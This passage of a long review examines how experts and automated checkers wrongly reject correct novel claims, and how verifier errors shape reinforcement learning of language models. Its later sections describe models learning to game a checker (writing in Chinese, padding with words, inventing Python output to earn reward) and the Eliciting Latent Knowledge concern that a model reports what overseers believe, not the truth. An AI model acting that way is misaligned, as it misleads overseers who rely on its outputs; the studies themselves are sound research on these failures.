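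*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a modern Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and they also chose new moves more often. The program that rated the moves is similar to those the players learned from, so some of the improvement could come from players imitating the moves such programs rate highly. But these programs beat every human, so those moves are worth imitating in Go.

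Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to transfer such knowledge deliberately in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for *concepts*, which they defined as directions in the internal activity of AlphaZero's neural network. To find one, they compared the lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse alternatives, and computed a direction that separated the two.

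Many such directions are useless to a human, so the researchers kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet choose the relevant moves. After training on examples of a concept, this network had to choose the right moves in new positions. The researchers also tested for novelty by checking whether a concept was easier to express with the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games than with those from human games.

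Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles built around the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles of the same kind, and solved new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to infer them from the moves.

The experiment had four participants and no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so it cannot separate the effect of the concepts from that of ordinary practice. AlphaZero's choice also served as the reference answer, so the grandmasters' improvement meant that they agreed with AlphaZero more often. This matters less in chess than it would in medicine, because AlphaZero had already shown its strength by winning games. Still, the experiment suggests that seeing relatively few well-chosen examples can raise the limit of what an expert can evaluate.

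### Findings: the bacterium and the ulcer

For much of the twentieth century, doctors attributed stomach and duodenal ulcers mainly to excess acid, often made worse by stress. Most also believed that bacteria could not thrive in stomach acid. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. He and a younger doctor, Barry Marshall, examined 100 consecutive patients having an endoscopy. In *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis and Peptic Ulceration* (1984), they reported the bacteria in 58 of them, including almost all those with an ulcer.

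The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall and Warren's abstract for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submitted. Specialists in bacteria were more receptive, and the pair presented the work at a conference in Brussels that September. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the full study nine months later.

The study showed an association, and sceptics could reasonably ask whether the bacteria caused the damage or settled in tissue that was already damaged. Many people also carried the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, without having an ulcer. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach but no ulcer, so his experiment supported only the claim that the bacterium causes inflammation.

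Much better evidence came from *Prospective Double-blind Trial of Duodenal Ulcer Relapse after Eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988), a trial of 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Patients were randomly assigned to an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, each with an antibiotic or a placebo. The infection persisted in everyone who took the acid reducer with the placebo and disappeared in 70% of those who took bismuth with the antibiotic. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers returned among patients who remained infected, compared with 21% among those free of the bacteria. This comparison is a little weaker because it groups patients by whether the infection cleared rather than by assigned treatment, but the difference is very large.

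In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005. In *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004), Kimball Atwood disputed the popular story that the profession ridiculed them for a decade. He argued that researchers took up the hypothesis quickly and accepted it about as fast as the evidence allowed. He seems largely right about the research. Rejecting the abstract was an error, though a brief one. But six years passed between the first full trial and the panel's recommendation, and the delay harmed patients who could have been cured in that time.

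Experts responded differently when OpenAI announced, on 26 October 2026, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely assumed to be true. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can solve problems such as 3-SAT in time that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, one must choose yes or no for each variable so that a list of conditions all hold. Inc. Russia reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the claim with Ryan Williams of MIT. At their request OpenAI immediately published the proof and a Lean version. These experts had an unusually strong reason to doubt the result, but they could look for an error directly in the proof, whereas the doctors of 1983 had to wait for a trial.

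### The rejections nobody remembers

These cases are famous because the claims turned out to be right, so they cannot show how often experts reject correct claims. Hsiang's proof, for example, is much less famous than Hales's. Few people remember a rejected medical hypothesis that later trials refuted, or credit those who rejected it. Since most surprising claims are wrong, the list of vindicated outsiders could grow every year even if experts judged almost everything correctly.

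Experts also correctly rejected an AI claim in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected at once. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Bloom rejected only the claim that the solutions were new, not the mathematics.

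Of these AI cases, move 37 comes closest to a correct claim that experts first dismissed and later accepted, though the commentators were speaking off the cuff and one of them reserved judgement. The OpenAI manuscripts may supply clearer examples. If the paper that the senior mathematician would have thrown away turns out to be correct, his reaction would count only as a near miss, because a false rejection would require a journal or another checker to have refused it. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, but it has not done so. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how reliable the model's claims are before OpenAI selects which ones to release.

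### Systematic evidence from journals and grant panels

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by starting with everything that experts reviewed, including what they rejected. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted about 6% of them. By the time of the study, 808 had been published somewhere, and the researchers compared their citation counts.

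Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to referees, and those with lower referee scores received fewer than those with higher scores. But the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without review.

Chance alone could have produced that last result. If the journals had picked 62 of the 808 articles at random, about as many as they accepted, the probability of missing all of the top 14 would have been roughly $(1 - 62/808)^{14}$, or about one in three. The result therefore shows that the journals failed to recognise the most influential papers, but not that they were prejudiced against them. A journal that accepts so few papers will reject most of the good ones even if its judgement is fairly good.

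Citations also measure influence rather than correctness. A wrong paper can attract many citations, including from people refuting it, and a rejected manuscript may have improved before it appeared elsewhere. The favourable half of the finding has also held up in economics. In *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), Card and DellaVigna studied nearly 30,000 submissions to four journals and found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted later citations.

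*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how expert reviewers treat novel research proposals. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and received 150 proposals on a medical topic. Each of 142 expert reviewers scored 15 proposals, giving 2,130 scores. The researchers assigned proposals to reviewers at random and withheld the applicants' names, so friendship and reputation could not easily explain any pattern in the scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in the literature.

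In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers gave highly novel proposals lower scores. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, which suggests that choosing a more specialised reviewer doesn't necessarily help an unusual idea. But the experiment did not establish whether the novel proposals would have succeeded, so it cannot distinguish prejudice from a sound forecast that such proposals fail more often.

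Seeing other reviewers' scores may make reviewers even more cautious. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) ran two further grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 projects. After each reviewer scored a project, the researchers showed them other scores, varied at random. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A panel that shares its scores could therefore reject a project that its members would have funded if they had voted separately.

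Some journals, however, have accepted novel work more often than less novel work. In *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) examined 20,538 manuscripts submitted to two biology journals and 6,785 submitted to 47 journals from a physics publisher. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of journals in the reference lists. The most novel fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. Manuscripts that also drew on conventional combinations did better still, so the journals seem to have favoured new work that built on familiar literature.

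The two results need not conflict, partly because keywords and reference lists capture different kinds of novelty. The reviewers also had different tasks, since a referee can examine the results in a novel manuscript, while a reviewer of a novel proposal has to predict results that nobody has yet obtained.

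## What does reinforcement learning do to correct answers that are rejected?

A researcher can send a rejected paper to another journal, but a model in training usually has only one checker. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of the group-based training introduced earlier, the algorithm turns each response's reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0 into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

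Here $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a stronger effect the larger the advantage is in size. Some versions don't divide by $\sigma$, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

### Three groups of eight responses

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, four correct and four wrong. The checker accepts two correct responses that are familiar but rejects the two that are novel, along with the four wrong ones. Then $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The familiar correct responses get an advantage of +1.73, while the novel correct responses get −0.58, the same as the wrong ones.

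A perfect checker would have given the four correct answers +1 and the four wrong ones −1. The false rejections therefore make training reinforce the familiar answers more strongly and discourage the novel ones instead of reinforcing them. The model still learns to answer the question correctly, but it becomes less likely to do so in a novel way.

Now suppose that the reference answer is wrong. Three responses match it, one is correct, and four are wrong in other ways. The three matching responses get an advantage of +1.29, and the other five, including the correct one, get −0.77. Training on this group makes a wrong answer more likely and the correct one less likely. With the right reference, the correct response would have had an advantage of +2.65, because the formula gives rarer successes a larger advantage.

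If the checker rejects all eight responses, the numerator and $\sigma$ are both 0, and implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ so that the advantages are 0. The question then provides no training signal, even if all eight responses were correct.

### Better or worse than chance

Youden's index (J) follows directly from the advantage formula. Let $T$ be the share of correct responses the checker accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones, so that J is $T - F$. The average advantage is $(T - \mu)/\sigma$ for correct responses and $(F - \mu)/\sigma$ for wrong ones. The difference between them is

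$$\frac{T - F}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

If J is positive, correct responses gain on wrong ones on average, and if J is negative, they lose ground. The three groups above cover the three possibilities:

| Group of eight | Responses accepted | Advantage of rejected correct responses | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel correct answers | 2 of 4 correct, 0 of 4 wrong | −0.58 | +0.50 |
| Wrong reference answer | 0 of 1 correct, 3 of 7 wrong | −0.77 | −0.43 |
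| Everything rejected | none | 0 | 0 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this difference to predict the course of training. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly and $\eta$ is the learning rate, their simplest model gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When J is above zero, $p$ shrinks towards 0 and the model learns. When J is zero, $p$ only drifts randomly with the sampling. When J is below zero, $p$ grows towards 1 and performance collapses. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python code while randomly flipping some of the verdicts. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

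They conclude that errors with a positive J change the speed of training but not its eventual result. At a J of 0.5, for example, training needs roughly twice as many steps. However, their equations imply that false rejections slow training especially in its later stages. Without false rejections, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, but with a constant rate of them it shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten times as much training instead of about three times as much. The slowdown occurs because almost all responses are correct by then, so most rejections are false and a wrong response is no longer unusual in being rejected.

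Developers also stop training at some point. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.3 led to a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were correct. Many training runs also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Accuracy then settles at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training might not close the gap.

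Under the theory, the model also cannot learn a novel correct answer that it never produces, because $p$ is then exactly 1 and the equation gives no change. Different kinds of correct answer also compete. Let $y_i$ be the share of correct responses that are of kind $i$. This share grows only if it is greater than the sum of all the squared shares. With two kinds at 60% and 40%, the threshold is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, so the more common kind grows and the other shrinks. In the long run, only the kind that was most common at the start remains.

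This happens even if the checker accepts every correct answer. A checker that rejects the rarer kind speeds up a loss that training would cause anyway. The competition depends on the update rule, though. Rad and colleagues also derive a version of the rule that penalises large steps, in which kinds of answer with equal advantages keep their proportions.

### A good average can hide a negative J

Suppose that 90% of the questions in a training set are within the checker's ability. On these it accepts 95% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.90. On the remaining 10% it accepts 20% of correct responses and 40% of wrong ones, so J is −0.20. If both sets have the same mix of correct and wrong responses, J for the whole training set is

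$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times (-0.20) = 0.79.$$

The algorithm compares responses to the same question, so the relevant J is the one for that question. If the model learned each question separately, it would improve on the 90% and get worse on the 10%. A developer who measured only the overall J would think the checker was good.

J can realistically be negative on hard questions. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer can do worse than chance, and if the reference answer is wrong, J is negative whenever a response matches it.

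In practice, though, a model doesn't learn each question separately. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) that reversed every verdict on 40% of the questions. J was −1 on those questions and +1 on the others, for an average of 0.2. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when no verdicts were reversed. What it learned from the questions with correct verdicts evidently carried over to the others.

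This is only partly reassuring. The reversed questions were chosen at random, so the model couldn't tell which ones rewarded wrong answers. Questions beyond a checker's ability are more likely to have something in common, such as a new field or a request for a proof, and a model could learn to answer that type of question differently. Also, a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, when the average J was 0.4.

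### Errors a model can avoid

Random errors are the easiest to analyse, but real checkers tend to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain property. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies such systematic errors using sums with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add errors to its verdicts and still know the model's true accuracy. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each question. Before training, both models got about 20% of the sums right.

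Some of the added errors were random, and others followed rules. Some rules rejected correct answers that contained "\\[", a common mark that opens a displayed formula, while others rejected correct answers that lacked it. The remaining rules accepted wrong answers that were close to the true value or contained a particular word. The table shows the share of new sums that each model got right on a single attempt after training.

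| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
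| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejection did Qwen very little harm. Egashira and colleagues describe its effect as a delay, in which the model first stops giving answers in the rejected form and then improves as usual. This description understates the harm to OLMo in two cases. OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random and 8.9 points lower when the checker required the formatting mark. More training might have closed these gaps, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have.

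In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every response that a language-detection program classified as English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. The rare correct answer that was accepted had a large advantage, +1.73 if it was the only one accepted in its group of four. Qwen learned to get correct answers accepted by writing in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo learned to do so by inserting repetitive English words, which made the program misclassify its responses but were of no use to readers.

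False acceptance was much more harmful. When near misses counted as correct, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the rewards in a group were then 1, so the models had almost nothing left to learn from and accuracy stopped improving, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The "python" rule caused a collapse, because the models learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output.

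The difference between the two words was the behaviour that came with them. "Certainly" often introduced sound arithmetic, whereas the invented program output was usually wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a separate model for each of dozens of three-word phrases that the checker would always accept. Among phrases that were common at the start, those that tended to occur in wrong answers led to collapse, and those that tended to occur in correct answers led to a plateau.

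The initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value was worse than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo, even though the one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Combining errors also affected the two models differently. In one test, the checker rejected responses in English and accepted any other response containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the word, and its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed completely.

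Using the exact checker at one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. The main results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, though the researchers trained it for only 250 steps.

The mild results for false rejection depend on the model having another correct answer that the checker accepts. In this task, a different language or layout was enough because the checker rejected answers only for their form. Rewording is much less likely to get a proof accepted if the judge cannot follow it, or a finding accepted if the judge rates it as false. Egashira and colleagues point out that if the checker rejects every answer in a domain, training in that domain can at best plateau. They did not test this experimentally, but it follows from the formula, since every group would be like the one in which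 the checker rejected all eight responses.

### False rejection by a real matcher

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured false rejection in a training set that developers use. They generated four answers to each of more than 250,000 math problems and graded them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based matcher. It rejected about 226,000 answers. Two language models then checked the rejected answers, and both classified about 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, as correct. The researchers examined 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models' classification of only one.

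The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were false. The share of correct answers that the matcher rejected was probably nearer 10%, if most of the roughly one million answers were in a format that the matcher could read.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight responses to each. Early in training, the matcher rejected every response to about 50% of the problems. By the language models' grading, only 35% had no correct response. So about 30% of the groups that the model learned nothing from, because every response was rejected, contained at least one correct answer.

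If a checker's errors were random and independent, it would rarely reject every correct answer in a group that contains several. A checker that rejected 20% of correct answers would reject all four in a group once in 625 times. Real errors cluster by question, because responses to the same question tend to share the form that the matcher can't read. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin (2026) that found a correlation of 0.53 between the matcher's failures within groups of eight, though the shared difficulty of the question may explain some of that correlation.

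Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to review every answer that the matcher rejects and recover the correct ones. This added 6% overhead to training. They tested the models trained with TinyV on four benchmarks, including HardVerify-Math, which they compiled from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check.

| Model and checker in training | HardVerify-Math | Average of all four benchmarks |
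|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, matcher alone | 58.64% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, matcher and TinyV | 68.68% | 54.46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher alone | 62.65% | 57.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher and TinyV | 69.08% | 59.97% |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These figures may be slightly too low, because Prime Verifier graded those benchmarks and would have rejected some correct answers there too. However, the researchers deliberately chose training problems on which the matcher made false rejections, so the gains from a typical training set would probably be smaller.

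Developers often avoid the problem by leaving out questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues tried this by training models on 5,000 problems with simple answers. These models scored 53.01% and 55.82% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the models trained on the harder-to-check problems with the matcher alone. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. For questions of the HardVerify-Math type, then, training on them with a checker that wrongly rejected many answers worked better than leaving them out.

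### When the only accepted answer is wrong

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than the studies of random errors. They studied wrong reference answers, starting with a dataset from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), who had used Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers as references and found that training on them still improved the model considerably.

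Many of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Zhu and Kang found 8 correct answers in a sample of 20, and a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5 and a matcher led them to remove 16.4% of the dataset. Some of the original references listed only one of several valid answers, and in other cases the matcher had missed an equivalent answer. These false rejections had made training on wrong answers look less harmful than it was.

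A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, where the references really were wrong, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct references, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. The average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong references solved fewer problems than it had before training.

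These references did so much damage because they were the model's own typical mistakes. The model could reproduce them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct references. Zhu and Kang describe a loop of confirmation bias, in which training rewards errors the model already tends to make and so reduces its incentive to explore other answers.

They also tried random whole numbers as reference answers. A response would seldom match one of these, so most groups should have had no effect on the model. Yet the trained model's accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This may be because the rare matches were nearly always wrong answers, and a single accepted response in a group of 16 has an advantage of +3.87.

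Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi point out that the optimistic and pessimistic studies examined different kinds of error. Random reversals leave correct answers with an advantage on average as long as J is positive, whereas a wrong reference answer makes the checker favour the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. The results from the groups of eight suggest, more specifically, that the harm from a false rejection depends on what else the checker accepts. If it accepts another correct answer to the question, as it did in most of the arithmetic tests, accuracy suffers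 little. If it accepts nothing, as in many of the groups that Xu and colleagues examined, the model learns nothing from the question. If it accepts only a wrong answer, the harm is serious because the model learns that answer at the expense of the correct one.

Even the mildest case does harm that accuracy doesn't measure, because a model that has learned to give only familiar correct answers gets the same score as one that can also find novel ones. Egashira and colleagues could see the change because switching to Chinese is obvious, but the loss of an unusual method of proof would be much harder to notice.

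### Correcting for the error rate

If developers know how often a checker makes each kind of error, they can try to compensate in training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues derive two ways of doing so. Let $\rho_0$ be the false acceptance rate and $\rho_1$ the false rejection rate, so that J is $1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1$. The backward correction replaces each observed reward $\tilde{r}$ with

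$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct answer then earns $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$ on average, and a wrong one earns 0, the same as with a perfect checker. The correction works only on average, so a correct answer that the checker rejects still gets −0.14.

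The backward correction needs both error rates, and dividing by J magnifies random fluctuations when J is small. The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate. It gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct answers then have an average weight of 0 and wrong ones an average of −0.7, so training still moves in the right direction. To estimate the false rejection rate, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected answers to a small model such as TinyV.

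The backward correction shifts and stretches all the rewards in a group equally, so subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it exactly. Gupta and Joshi note that developers apply the corrections after that step. Egashira and colleagues regard the result as effectively a change in the learning rate, which fits the theory that random errors mainly affect the speed of training.

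When Cai and colleagues added random errors at these rates, both corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy in all four models they trained. The forward correction also worked well when the estimated error rate was somewhat off. The gains were smaller when the errors came from a real matcher, between 1.2 and 2.8 points according to Gupta and Joshi.

Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question and every answer, and questions beyond the checker's ability violate this assumption. The earlier example checker, with a J of 0.90 on most questions and −0.20 on the rest, accepts 8.5% of wrong answers and rejects 12.5% of correct ones over the whole training set. With these rates, the backward correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1.16 and a rejected one −0.11. On the questions beyond the checker's ability, correct answers then receive about 0.15 on average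 and wrong ones about 0.40. Wrong answers still receive more because the correction only divides the difference between the two averages by the overall J, 0.79, which is positive.

Zhu and Kang's experiments support this. They gave the forward correction the true error rate for a dataset in which half the references were wrong, and it still did not consistently improve on ordinary training. It also failed on the database queries, where one of the models did considerably worse with the correction than without it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can depend on the content of an answer and leave that problem to future work.

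A separate error rate for each question would solve the problem in principle, but to know that J is negative on a question, a developer has to know which responses are correct, and could then reward those directly. Estimating the rate with a second model, such as TinyV, has a similar limitation. TinyV can recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, but if neither it nor the matcher can verify a correct claim, TinyV confirms the false rejection and the estimated rate is too low.

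## Do models learn to report what the checker believes?

A model that can predict its checker's verdicts can get a perfect score even when the verdicts are wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argued that training may therefore teach a model to report what a person would conclude, even when the model has better information. They ran no experiments, so they showed only that this could happen.

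### The translator and the simulator

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people rate the predicted videos. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To predict such a video, the system must represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. The developers therefore add a second component, the *reporter*, which reads that state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only simple scenarios reliably, so the developers train the reporter on those and hope it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones.

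Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds the part of the internal state that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. They agree in every scenario that people understand. If a thief has tampered with the camera in a way no person could detect, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

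Suppose the developers collect 1,000 labels, and 50 contain errors the labeller would repeat, perhaps because the same camera trick always works. The translator matches 950 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator unless it is harder to learn. If the 50 errors were random slips, the simulator couldn't predict them either, and both reporters would match about 950.

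Collecting more labels of the same quality makes this worse. With a million labels, the translator falls 50,000 labels behind, while the simulator is no harder to learn. The same reasoning applies outside the vault. In 1980, most doctors would have marked "a bacterium causes ulcers" as false every time they saw it. A model that had inferred the truth from medical records would have lost marks for saying so.

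Christiano and colleagues considered such errors manageable. For instance, if the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, they thought training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Developers could also penalise only answers that people confidently judge to be wrong, or recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter. They were more worried about perfect labels, because both reporters then fit the labels equally well, and which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

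They use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, to show how the simulator could be simpler than the translator. In their version, the AI system models every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects that move around. The translator has to store each object's exact pattern of cells, so its complexity grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. Its complexity grows more slowly, so it is simpler than the translator when the objects are large enough.

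The Alignment Research Center, where the argument originated, later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for giving more variable answers. The simulator can earn this reward by choosing at random among the situations consistent with the video, which makes its answers more variable but no more truthful.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a similar problem by replacing the human labeller with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, on which it made many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. As a ceiling, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

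$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only imitated its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

The students, from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, beat their supervisors in nearly every test. Training counted the correct answer as an error whenever the supervisor's label was wrong. A student that outperforms its supervisor therefore still gives some correct answers that the supervisor would reject, which a model that only simulated its supervisor would not do.

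The gain varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. On the third task, predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, it was usually around 0.1. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

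The students also copied errors. Burns and colleagues found that a student often agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the questions in the example above have two possible answers and the student agrees with the supervisor on 75% of them. The student must then repeat the supervisor's mistake on 20% of the questions, which is half of the 40% that the supervisor gets wrong.

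Some students with much weaker supervisors improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the training examples once. They had apparently started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping each run at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language questions, but finding that point requires correct labels.

Larger students had more capacity to learn the supervisor's errors, but they copied fewer of them than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that language models have difficulty copying the mistakes of smaller models. In the vault example's terms, the simulator may have been the harder reporter to learn.

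The researchers tested this explanation by making the errors easy to copy. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random, keeping label accuracy the same, the student did substantially better than its labels. This fits the example with 1,000 labels, where repeatable errors, unlike random ones, favour the simulator.

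Changing the training objective can also reduce copying. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language questions rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, mainly because the student repeated fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. The method helped little or did harm in some other settings, such as when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor.

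Another possible remedy is to train only on questions the supervisor can answer. Burns and colleagues tried this with correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. Training improved the models' performance on the test puzzles overall, but on the hard ones they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments differ from human supervision in two important ways. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they may be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small model's. The student models' earlier training data also included human answers to similar questions, which probably made the correct answers easier to bring out. Both differences suggest that the results overstate how reliably a model would report correct claims that no person has yet accepted.

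### When the supervisor's errors are systematic

Later theoretical work tries to explain why students don't just copy their weak teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common assumptions: that the student can represent more than the teacher, that its training penalises complexity more heavily or differently, or that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. The last assumption is consistent with the declining scores in the original experiments. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and finds that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit what the student can gain.

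Several of these theories relate the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the inequality in this form:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

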